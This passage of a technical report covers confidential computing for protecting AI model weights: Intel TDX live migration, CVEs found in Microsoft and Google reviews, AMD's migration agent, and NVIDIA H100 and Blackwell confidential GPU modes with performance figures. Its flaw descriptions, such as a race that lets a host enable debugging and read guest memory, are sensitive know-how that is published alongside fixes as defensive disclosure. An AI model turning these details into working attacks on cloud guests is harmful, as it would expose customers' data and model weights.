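For these reasons, Intel counts the migration TD as part of the software that the customer must trust. A guest that can migrate may end up on any server the migration TD accepts, so Intel describes the guest's effective trusted base as the operator's whole pool of servers, each with its own TDX module and migration TD. If a policy accepts 1,000 servers and one of them runs a TDX module with a known flaw, the host can move the guest to that server and exploit the flaw.

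Any company, including the operator, can write the migration TD and choose its policy, because the TDX module doesn't enforce a particular one. Intel publishes the source code of its own version, *MigTD*, but describes it as sample code that shows the concept. MigTD's standard policy file lists types of server processor and the security level that each must meet. If the other server falls short, MigTD withholds the key and reports an error.

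Small changes to the build can remove this protection. One build command in Intel's instructions includes the option `test_disable_ra_and_accept_all`, which, judging by its name, turns off remote attestation and accepts every peer. This is useful for testing, but an operator that used such a build in production could migrate a guest to any machine.

A customer can detect the substitution by checking the migration TD's hash in the attestation report. To know which hash to expect, the customer needs to build the migration TD from source code they have examined, or rely on someone who has. Intel supplies a container in which different people can compile the code and get identical files, and a tool that calculates the hash.

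The policy needs the same check. Part of it may be built into the migration TD and so affect the TD's initial measurement, while the host may supply other parts later. Intel expects the migration TD to record those later parts in separate run-time measurement registers, and says the hash in the customer's report should include these registers. If the hash omits them, the host can loosen the policy without changing the hash.

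The customer may be able to check all this only once. After a migration, a new attestation report would describe the new server, but Intel doesn't require the guest to produce one, and the guest arrives with the disk key already in its memory. When the customer's key server first releases that key, it in effect approves every server the policy allows.

### The Microsoft review

Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) published the first of the two reviews, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, in August. They spent four months reviewing version 1.5 of the TDX module and the software that loads it. They read the source code and design documents, and built an emulator that runs the module without TDX hardware. They examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration.

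| Vulnerability | CVE number | Severity out of 10 | Intel's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged attestation through migration | CVE-2023-47855 | 6.0 | The destination module works out the migration TD's hash itself |
| Replacement of a migration TD after attestation | CVE-2023-47855 | 6.0 | Intel removed the rebinding feature |
| Outdated hash after rebinding | CVE-2023-47855 | 6.0 | Intel removed the rebinding feature |
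| Missing checks on imported data | CVE-2023-45745 | 7.9 | The module checks the data |
| Processor tracing active inside the TDX module | CVE-2024-39283 | 7.2 | The host can no longer change the setting |
| Ordinary guests could trigger their own shutdown | CVE-2024-22374 | 6.5 | A processor update checks permissions earlier |

The forged attestation came from a circular design. Normally, the TDX module measures a guest's code while the host builds the guest, and later puts the result in the attestation report. The module on a destination server didn't measure the guest during the build, so it has to take the measurements from the data it imports. Only the session keys protect that data, and the migration TDs handle those keys, so the measurements are only as reliable as the migration TDs.

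The customer was supposed to judge the migration TD by its hash, but that hash was part of the same imported data, so a dishonest migration TD could help forge it. A host with its own guest and migration TD could have made the guest's report match that of a customer's guest. The customer's key server would then have sent the disk key to a guest that the host controlled.

Turning migration off did not prevent this, because the TDX module checked that a guest was migratable when exporting it but not when importing it. The forged report could therefore also describe a guest that couldn't migrate. Hania and colleagues add that the operator didn't have to be involved in the forgery. Another customer with access to part of the cloud's internal network might have forged a report when the operator migrated that customer's guest.

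Intel removed the circularity by having the destination module calculate the hash from the migration TD bound to the guest there, instead of importing it. A malicious migration TD on the destination therefore shows up in the guest's report. If the attacker uses a genuine one there, it won't exchange keys with a malicious one on the source. The module also no longer imports guests that aren't marked as migratable.

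Two more of the flaws came from a feature that let a host reconnect a guest to a migration TD it had used before. The module identified the migration TD by an ID number rather than its hash, because the hash can change while the migration TD runs. A host that forged this number could have replaced the migration TD of a guest that had already passed attestation and received its secrets. The customer's report also kept showing the old hash after the migration TD had changed, even without a forgery. Intel removed the feature and said it would reconsider it if a need arose.

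The remaining migration flaw was a missing check on imported values. One of these values was an index that should have been between 0 and 3. A larger index made the module read or write outside the intended part of its own memory.

One of the two flaws outside migration let a host switch on a processor tracing feature while the TDX module was running. The processor would then write its log over the module's memory, which could give the host control of the module and so of every confidential VM on the server. The other flaw let a program crash the ordinary virtual machine it was running in, but didn't reveal any data.

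The severity scores are a poor guide to the danger for a model's owner. The forged attestation scored 6.0, a "medium", although it could have given a host the key to the weights. The scoring system, CVSS, lowers the score of a flaw that only a privileged user can exploit. That makes sense on an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything, but not in confidential computing, which is meant to keep the administrator out.

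### The Google review

Google's team examined version 1.5 in the second and third quarters of 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, mainly for live migration and for running virtual machines inside a confidential VM. About 8,000 of those lines define guest settings and the tables that migration needs. Google had reviewed version 1.0 without TDX hardware, but this time the team had a server to test its findings on. It also used Google's Gemini models to help look for flaws.

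The team found five vulnerabilities. One gave a host full access to a guest, and the others leaked memory belonging to the TDX module.

| CVE number | Severity out of 10 | Where the flaw was | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Import of a guest's settings | All of a migratable guest's private memory |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Import of data other than memory pages | Up to 8 KB of the TDX module's memory |
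| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Guest access to special processor registers | Part of the TDX module's memory |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Release of memory keys and virtual processors | Part of the TDX module's memory |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Binding of a migration TD | Part of the TDX module's memory |

The three flaws that scored 4.1 involve speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed and can leave traces of data it shouldn't have read. The 8 KB leak came from a faulty calculation of how much imported data was left to process. It is far smaller than the 140 GB of weights, but it could reveal where the module keeps its code and data, which could help an attacker exploit another flaw. Three of the five vulnerabilities, including the most serious, were in functions that exist to support migration.

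CVE-2025-30513 could turn a migratable guest into a debuggable one, whose memory the host is allowed to read. It is a "time of check to time of use" flaw, in which a value changes after the software checks it but before the software uses it.

When the TDX module imports a guest's settings, it checks that the guest is migratable and that debugging is off. The import can take some time, so the module can pause it to let the host handle other events. During a pause, the module still classed the guest as uninitialised, so the function for building a new guest would accept it. That function could overwrite the debug setting even if it then failed with an error. When the import resumed, the module didn't check the setting again.

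The host normally can't change a guest's debug attribute after creating the guest, so a customer can rely on the attribute after attestation. Migration creates the guest again on the destination. The customer could have checked the original guest, seen that debugging was off and sent the disk key before the host began the migration that switched debugging on.

With debugging on, the host could request the migration data's decryption key from the destination module and use it to read all of the guest's private memory. Swidowski and colleagues extracted this key in a demonstration that used one server as both source and destination. They also point out that a host could start such a migration and never finish it, reading the original guest's memory while that guest kept running, so a customer watching the model's answers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

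Intel fixed the flaw by adding a separate state to the module for a guest whose import has begun. The function for building new guests doesn't accept a guest in that state, so it can't change the guest's settings while the import is interrupted.

Intel (2026) lists the affected versions as 1.5.20 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with E-cores, and 2.0.12 and earlier on other Xeon 6 models. According to Swidowski and colleagues, versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25, 2.0.14 and later fix all five vulnerabilities, with the exact version depending on the processor. Intel supplied the updates between September and December 2025 and published the details on 10 February 2026.

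After publication, Intel began a process that lets customers tell from an attestation report whether a server has the latest fixes. This helps only if the customer's key server requires a minimum version. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel signature would still send the disk key to a guest on a server without the fixes.

Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five vulnerabilities against its confidential VM customers. This is reassuring about Google's cloud, but it is weak evidence about other clouds because Google doesn't offer live migration for TDX guests, and CVE-2025-30513 works only on a guest that the host has marked as migratable.

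Until the fix is in place everywhere, Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is disabled for their guests. This check depends on Intel's earlier repairs, because the forged attestation that Microsoft's team found could also have falsified the migratable bit. A customer who wants no migration can have the key server reject any report that has this bit set to 1 or shows a migration TD. A customer who accepts migration should require a policy that excludes servers with older modules, because a lax policy could let a host move the guest from a patched server to a vulnerable one.

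Neither review covered the code of the migration TD. Microsoft's team examined the TDX module and its loaders, and Google's team left the migration TD out, saying it wasn't ready. Neither team reviewed the source code of MCHECK, the Intel firmware that checks a server's configuration before TDX starts. Microsoft's team excluded it, and Google's had no access to the code. Google's review also left out attacks that reveal which parts of its memory a guest uses.

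The reviews support the claim that Intel has fixed the flaws the two teams found, but not that a host can no longer misuse migration. Google's team found its most serious flaw in the import code, where Microsoft's team had already found missing checks. Neither team has yet given the same scrutiny to the migration TD, which handles the keys and decides where a guest may go.

### AMD's migration agent

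AMD calls its equivalent of the migration TD a migration agent. In AMD's original design for SEV-SNP, the agent is also a separate confidential VM. A launch setting on the customer's guest allows or forbids an agent, and the guest's attestation report identifies any agent it has. The agent controls where the guest may move, so the customer must trust it for the same reason as under TDX.

TDX differs from AMD's original design mainly in which component encrypts the memory. The TDX module does this on the server's main processor and can use several cores at once, whereas AMD's design uses the small security processor, which is far too slow for large guests.

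AMD and others have therefore turned to agents that run inside the guest, on the main processor. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik put theirs in the guest's firmware, the code that runs before the operating system. Such an agent reads the guest's memory in plaintext and encrypts it itself, so it has more direct access to the weights than Intel's migration TD, which only passes on keys. In practice the difference is small, since a dishonest migration TD can let the host decrypt everything.

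An agent inside the guest is easier to attest because the customer can check it, as part of the guest's firmware, through the measurement of the guest's starting code. Under TDX, the migration TD has its own hash, and Microsoft's review showed that many things can go wrong when trust in one confidential VM depends on another.

AMD's agent can also support stored snapshots, which Intel's protocol excludes. But an encrypted snapshot would stay sensitive for as long as anyone held its key, because a thief who copied it could later get the key through a flaw in the agent.

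### Whether any cloud offers it

As of early December 2026, none of the three largest clouds clearly offers live migration of TDX or SEV-SNP guests as a generally available feature. Microsoft is the closest. It made its four current series of TDX machines generally available in February 2026 (simranparkhe, 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*). In June, Schwiger reported that Microsoft was rolling out live migration to the same four series, but Microsoft's later announcements don't confirm that the rollout has finished.

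Confidential VMs at Google and AWS still have to stop for maintenance, except for some Google guests that use plain SEV. Google has live-migrated those in production since 26 February 2024, according to Google Cloud's *release notes*.

Microsoft's four TDX series are general-purpose and memory-optimised machines, not GPU machines. According to Microsoft, the largest have 512 GiB of memory, enough to hold the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model and run it on the CPU. Model owners are more likely to use these machines for supporting tasks, such as running the key server. A successful attack on that server could expose the disk keys of every model it serves.

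A customer loses nothing by refusing migration for a guest with a GPU, because the clouds can't live-migrate it. The choice is harder for a key server, which should stay available during maintenance. If Microsoft marks its TDX guests as migratable by default, a customer who follows Google's advice must reject them or find a way to turn migration off. A customer who accepts migration needs to know which migration TD Microsoft uses, what its policy allows and how to reproduce its hash.

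## One confidential GPU: NVIDIA's H100

A confidential VM protects weights in main memory, but an inference server normally uses the copy in the GPU's HBM. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a mode that also blocks the host's access to that copy. In the basic version of this mode, the operator passes one GPU through to a confidential VM. A 70-billion-parameter model is too big for a single H100, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, fits. Its weights take up about 60 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

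### Starting the GPU

The host turns on confidential mode before the guest starts. A small memory chip attached to the GPU stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset. That reset also erases any data the previous customer left.

The GPU then boots in stages, and each stage verifies the next one's software before starting it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IBM Research and Ohio State University study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traces the order. A security processor on the GPU starts first. It verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The GSP then starts SEC2, a processor that handles several security tasks in confidential mode. The GSP's firmware comes from the driver inside the guest, but the security processor runs it only if NVIDIA has signed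 it. A host therefore can't substitute firmware of its own, although it might try an old signed version with a known flaw.

Next, the guest's driver and the GSP use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The host relays their messages but can't work out the secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys that the two sides derive from it. Six protect communication with the GSP and six with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for the kernel and one per direction for ordinary programs.

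The guest requests the GPU's attestation report over this connection, so the host can't answer with a report from a different GPU. A verifier program in the guest checks a chain of five certificates, from the key that signed the report up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then detects old versions and wrong settings by comparing the report's measurements, which are hashes of firmware and settings, with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

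In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. The verifier normally does this, but a user can also do it by hand (NVIDIA 2025, August release notes). The ready mark therefore doesn't prove that anyone has checked the GPU, so the customer's key server should check the GPU's report itself.

### Loading the weights

The guest decrypts the model files in its private memory, which the GPU can't read. So the driver re-encrypts the weights with a copy engine's key and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer in shared memory. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext by DMA, decrypts it inside the GPU and writes the plaintext to a protected region of HBM. Results return the same way, except that the copy engine encrypts them and the driver decrypts them.

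As in TDX live migration, AES-256-GCM lets the receiver detect any change to a block. The receiver also rejects an old block that the host resends, because both sides keep a counter that advances with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) add in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA's software can replace the key before the counter runs out.

| Where the weights are | Form | What stops the host from reading them |
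|---|---|---|
| The guest's private memory | Plaintext to the guest | The CPU's encryption and access checks |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe bus | Ciphertext | The host doesn't have the copy engine's key |
| Protected region of HBM | Plaintext | The GPU's firewall |

Early H100 systems could move only about 4 GB per second this way, because the CPU had to encrypt the data on its side. At that speed, the 60 GB of weights in the example take 15 seconds to load. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) advises customers to use version 3.5.0 or later of OpenSSL, the driver's encryption library, because these versions encrypt faster on recent processors.

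The protected region can cover about 90 percent of HBM, or 72 GB on an H100. The firewall blocks the host from reading or writing the region over PCIe. A compute engine that has used the region can't access memory outside it, so a faulty program can't copy weights to the unprotected part of HBM. The copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first.

The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. Their program read the whole 16 MB register window 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads per GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero and only 0.02 percent, or 1,042 reads, returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those 1,042 registers do, so Gu and colleagues couldn't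 tell whether any of them are sensitive, and they asked NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them.

### Whether HBM is encrypted

The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM, even in confidential mode. NVIDIA's documents can make it sound as though the GPU encrypts its memory, as a confidential VM's processor does. Nertney and Mandakolathur, for example, mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". But everywhere else they describe the GPU encrypting data only as it enters or leaves the chip.

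NVIDIA's release notes support this reading. NVIDIA specifies that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic with its memory chips, which are outside the GPU's package. For the H100, it describes encryption only for transfers between the GPU and the guest. Gu and colleagues also conclude that the H100 protects HBM only by controlling access to it.

NVIDIA says it leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted because the memory sits inside the GPU's package, where common tools for tapping a bus can't reach it. This also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed. NVIDIA dismisses opening the package to probe the memory as impractical.

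Only the H100's firewall therefore protects the weights in HBM, and a host that got past it would get them in plaintext. A confidential VM's main memory has both access checks and encryption, so a host that got past SEV-SNP's checks would still get only ciphertext.

The GPU also needs to wipe its memory between customers, since the host can reassign a GPU from one guest to another. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and erases the memory before that memory becomes visible on the bus again.

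### The IBM-led study

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, but not that of the GPU's firmware or the CUDA user-mode driver, which programs use to send work to the GPU. Gu and colleagues studied the system on a server with H100 SXM5 GPUs, the version made for multi-GPU boards. They modified the open drivers to record what passed between the guest and the GPU, and replaced OpenSSL with a modified copy that recorded the CUDA driver's encryption calls. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a dishonest host could. They divided the traffic into six paths.

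| Path | What it carries | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Requests to manage the GPU, and its replies | Addresses, message headers and positions in the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | The time each transfer takes |
| GPU memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a new report arrives |
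| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Set-up commands (read only), queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase memory that a program has released | The orders (read only) and completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, users' data, GPU programs and launch commands | Largely unknown, because the driver is closed |

Gu and colleagues didn't obtain weights through any of these paths. They conclude that confidential mode protects bulk data but not always the information around it.

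The driver encrypts the contents of each command to the GSP but not the table of addresses that shows where the commands are. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can easily find it by checking the start of each 4 KB page for a number that matches the page's address. The host can then use the table to find the message headers, which can reveal what type of command the guest has sent. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command. Gu and colleagues say this could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but they didn't demonstrate such an attack.

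The timing leak is less important for weights, which appear to travel through the copy engines rather than the GSP. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 of the small transfers that the GSP handles for managing the GPU. Those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host could guess a transfer's size from its timing. They also consider the exposed fault pointer a low risk, since such faults are rare.

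The completion signals are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt messages but can't encrypt them. When the guest releases GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 a signed order to wipe it. The host can't alter the order, but it could forge the signal that the wipe has finished. The driver might then reuse memory that still contains old data. That memory would remain behind the firewall, so the forgery alone wouldn't give the host any weights.

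Gu and colleagues took one of these weaknesses more seriously in 2026 than in 2025. A host can redirect the queue through which the unified-memory driver sends commands to SEC2, although SEC2 rejects any command without a valid signature. They first treated this as a way to disrupt the service, which confidential computing doesn't try to prevent. In the 2026 version, they say it exposes information and could partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's work. They recommend encrypting the queue data on both this path and the GSP's.

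Outsiders know least about CUDA, the path that carries the weights. Gu and colleagues saw the closed-source driver collect the copy engines' keys, and inferred that it uses them to encrypt weights and GPU programs. They couldn't observe how it protects the commands that launch those programs, so they described only how a sound design would work. They also couldn't determine how SEC2 gets its firmware, or which processor signs the attestation report. In its patents, NVIDIA says SEC2 signs the report, but in one presentation it says the security processor that boots first does.

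Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but neither version of the study mentions a reply. Newer drivers have separate keys for memory wiping, whereas older ones reused the keys for unified memory. The researchers don't say whether this change was related to their report.

### Migration and checkpoints

Confidential mode blocks the operator's usual ways of copying HBM. On an ordinary GPU, NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool can move a program's GPU memory into host memory. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that trying this in confidential mode gave the error "operation not supported". NVIDIA's staff confirmed that neither checkpoints nor live migration works in this mode. They called migration delicate because a malicious operator could move a customer's data to its own machine, but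 said NVIDIA was investigating it.

There is no sign that this has changed. NVIDIA's release notes and operations guide from late 2025 don't announce either function. On ordinary servers, live migration of a GPU guest depends on vGPU, but NVIDIA's *Platform Support* allows only passthrough, not vGPU, for its early-access confidential containers. Google still listed live migration as unsupported for its confidential H100 machines in October 2026.

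Even moving the model to another GPU in the same server would require new protocols. The session keys belong to one guest and one GPU, and the GPU must be reset, which erases its memory, before it can begin a second key exchange. The destination GPU would need its own attestation and keys, and the source GPU would need a way to send it the model's state without exposing that state to the host.

The same rule can affect a customer who never tries to migrate. NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode this destroys the session keys, so the customer has to reset the GPU and load the weights again. NVIDIA therefore tells customers to turn on persistence mode, in which a small background program keeps the driver loaded.

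The guest can still save the weights itself. Its programs can copy data from HBM to the guest's private memory through the encrypted path, then write it to an encrypted disk. A training program can save its usual checkpoints this way.

### Dumps, profiling and developer mode

A hypervisor dump of a confidential VM contains no readable weights, but the driver inside the guest writes dumps of GPU programs, which could contain plaintext weights, as process dumps could. NVIDIA's 2025 lists of unsupported features don't include these dumps, so confidential mode may not disable them. To protect the weights, the customer has to turn the dumps off or save them to a disk that only the guest can decrypt.

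Confidential mode also restricts the operator's hardware tools. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing the hardware remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential mode the GPU gives this controller only general information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips.

Customers also lose some tools and features. The GPU turns off its performance counters, which record how hard its parts are working, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. The firewall blocks NVIDIA's Nsight profiling tools, and NVIDIA warns that CUDA's timing function gives inaccurate results. According to the operations guide, customers also cannot divide one GPU between several guests or use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly.

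NVIDIA offers a mode called CC-DevTools for developers who need to profile their programs. The mode keeps the encryption and bounce buffers but turns the performance counters back on. It exposes much less than the debug attribute in Intel's TDX.

A dishonest host could still start a GPU in developer mode to learn more about the program running on it. According to NVIDIA's list of known issues, a GPU in developer mode is also already marked as ready when it starts, so the driver accepts work before anyone has checked the attestation report. The report identifies the mode and attestation then fails, but a customer whose software checks only the ready mark, instead of waiting for that result, could load weights without noticing.

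### What confidential mode costs

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured how much the protection slows a model down. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-7B in both ordinary and confidential mode on Google's A3 High machine, with one 80 GB H100 and 234 GB of main memory.

In the first test, requests arrived at a fixed rate of 10 per second for Mistral and 5 per second for Qwen. In the second, the researchers kept the number of requests in progress constant by starting a new one whenever one finished. The table's last row gives results for 100 simultaneous requests to Mistral and 50 to Qwen. A token is a word or part of a word.

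| Measurement | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, confidential | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
| Tokens per second for each request | 28.5 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| Average wait for the first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
| Requests completed per second, second test | 1.54 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

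Wang and colleagues report that throughput in the second test differed by 11.5 to 20.2 percent between the two modes. They divide the difference by the throughput in confidential mode, so these percentages are the extra capacity an owner needs to match an ordinary server. The loss is about 10 to 17 percent of ordinary throughput.

The waits of several minutes in the first test were mostly time spent in a growing queue, because the server was overloaded. Judging from the figures, each answer was about 1,000 tokens long, so even in ordinary mode the server could complete only about 1.5 Mistral requests per second while 10 were arriving. Confidential mode lengthened the average wait by 22 percent for Mistral and 28 percent for Qwen, but the increase might be very different on a server with spare capacity.

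The second test better shows how the server behaves as load increases. With Qwen, the confidential server reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary one kept improving until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. At 40 and 50 requests, with both servers near their limits, the difference was only 9.7 percent. An owner who tested the server only under light load could therefore underestimate how many machines the service needs.

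At 32 and 48 simultaneous requests, Mistral's median wait for the first token was about a fifth shorter in confidential mode, even though the server completed fewer requests per second. Encryption can't make the model faster, so the requests probably queued differently. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure which part of the system caused the slowdown. Encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU may contribute, because they exchange commands and results throughout a response. The weights cross the PCIe bus only once, when the model loads. TDX can also slow down the serving software on the CPU. The GPU's arithmetic and memory are unlikely causes, since the H100 works on plaintext in HBM at full speed. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own tests of its newer Blackwell GPUs.

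Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark with Secure Boot turned off, which also limits its use as a guide to secure deployments. Secure Boot checks signatures on the software that starts the guest. They do not claim that the configuration was fully secure. For a similar server with one H100, they suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity at first, then testing with the owner's model and traffic.

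## Inference and training across many confidential GPUs

When a model is spread over several GPUs, they have to exchange data while it runs. Inside a server, the data travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches. Between servers, it travels over an InfiniBand or Ethernet network. The H100's single-GPU confidential mode blocks other GPUs from reaching the protected memory rather than protecting this traffic.

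The data crossing these links depends on how the software divides the model. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs add up their partial results for each layer in a step called an all-reduce. Those results are activations, which can reveal something about users' text but aren't weights. In fully sharded training, the weights themselves cross the links, so anyone who recorded all the traffic into one GPU for a single training step would have nearly the whole model.

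### Protected PCIe on Hopper

NVIDIA offers a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe for its Hopper-generation H100 and H200. The operator passes all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in a server through to one confidential VM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs goes through encrypted bounce buffers, as it does with a single GPU, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

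Giving the whole server to one guest keeps other customers' GPUs off these links. The guest also gets attestation reports for the switches, so it can check the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs.

Someone with physical access to the server could still tap NVLink. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms this but lists obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to decode it is probably hard to get. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. The reply calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

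Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the VM is running. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and that the program will crash if a key runs out of unused starting values. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the VM, start another and load the weights again.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink. A confidential VM can have up to eight Blackwell GPUs, and the traffic between them is encrypted.

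| Link | Hopper with Protected PCIe | Blackwell in multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink and NVSwitch | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU to its own HBM, inside the package | Plaintext | NVIDIA specifies no encryption |
| Server to server, over the network | Left to the guest | Left to the guest |

NVIDIA added this support after Blackwell's launch. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. A user later reported in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink on driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use in confidential containers, which run each group of containers inside its own confidential VM. Version 1.1.0 of the same software adds the B300. In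 multi-GPU mode, the operator must assign every GPU in the server to the same confidential VM, so a customer who needs three GPUs on an eight-GPU server has to take all eight.

### The B200 study

The most detailed public measurements of this mode come from Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor, so they have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. They measured only performance, assumed the system was secure, and left out start-up time, attestation and traffic between servers.

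Khan and colleagues used one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same disks, model files and GPUs, and restarted the machine between runs. An early run without these controls suggested a loss of 16 percent for a workload whose real loss was 2 percent.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% less throughput |
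| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% less |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion parameters | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% less |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% less |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | Usually about 1% less, at worst 6.5% |
| Training a dense 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 | Steps take 13% longer |
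| Training a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters | 8 | Steps take 11% longer |
| Training the dense model with 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | Steps take 24% longer |

They summarise these results as a loss of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference, 30 to 40 percent for poor configurations, and 10 to 13 percent for training. The training range leaves out the 8-bit run, which may not be typical. Even without protection, its steps were 4 percent slower than the 16-bit ones, although 8-bit arithmetic is supposed to be faster.

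### Where the time goes

Part of the slowdown occurs each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode but 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to pass through an encrypted channel. With eight GPUs in the confidential VM, a launch took about 31 microseconds. A language model can need nearly 200 launches per token.

A CUDA graph avoids most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches that the CPU can start with a single command. Khan and colleagues wrote a small test program that imitates a model producing text, with about 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one. They estimate the extra time at 12 microseconds per launch. Without a graph, this gives 2.2 milliseconds per step, but the measured difference was 3.7 milliseconds, so the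 estimate is better treated as a minimum.

Serving software often can't record everything in one graph. In a test, vLLM split each step into about 185 launches, and throughput with eight requests at a time fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Larger batches would reduce the relative loss, because each step takes longer while the added delay stays the same.

Copying each new token back to the CPU can slow serving even more. Ordinary serving software starts the next step while this copy is in progress. In confidential mode the scheduler has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. This caused the loss of 34 to 39 percent with Qwen3-8B. Khan and colleagues moved the copy to a separate thread, and in a single-GPU test the average time per output token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. Popular serving programs didn't yet include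 this change as standard, so an owner should check for it before accepting any published figure.

The rest of the overhead comes from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent, depending on how the GPU made the transfer, and increased the time for a small write to another GPU from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For collective operations, which involve all the GPUs at once, the study reports a loss of about 10 percent, but its all-reduce figures, 185 GB per second without encryption and 156 with it, imply nearly 16 percent.

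During inference, most of this overhead comes from processing the prompt. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once and have to wait for it. The model then produces one token per step for each request, and the small exchanges mostly overlap with reading the weights from HBM. Longer answers spread the prompt's overhead over more tokens, which is why the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 14.4 percent with short answers to about 3 percent with long ones. A service that classifies documents in a few words should expect a higher loss than 1 to 3 percent.

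Using fewer GPUs can also help. Four B200s ran MiniMax-M2.7 at 94 percent of the speed of eight, with about half the relative loss from encryption. Khan and colleagues recommend expert parallelism over tensor parallelism for long prompts because it avoids the all-reduce in the attention layers. As prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5 percent with tensor parallelism but fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent without it. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the type of parallelism may not explain the whole difference.

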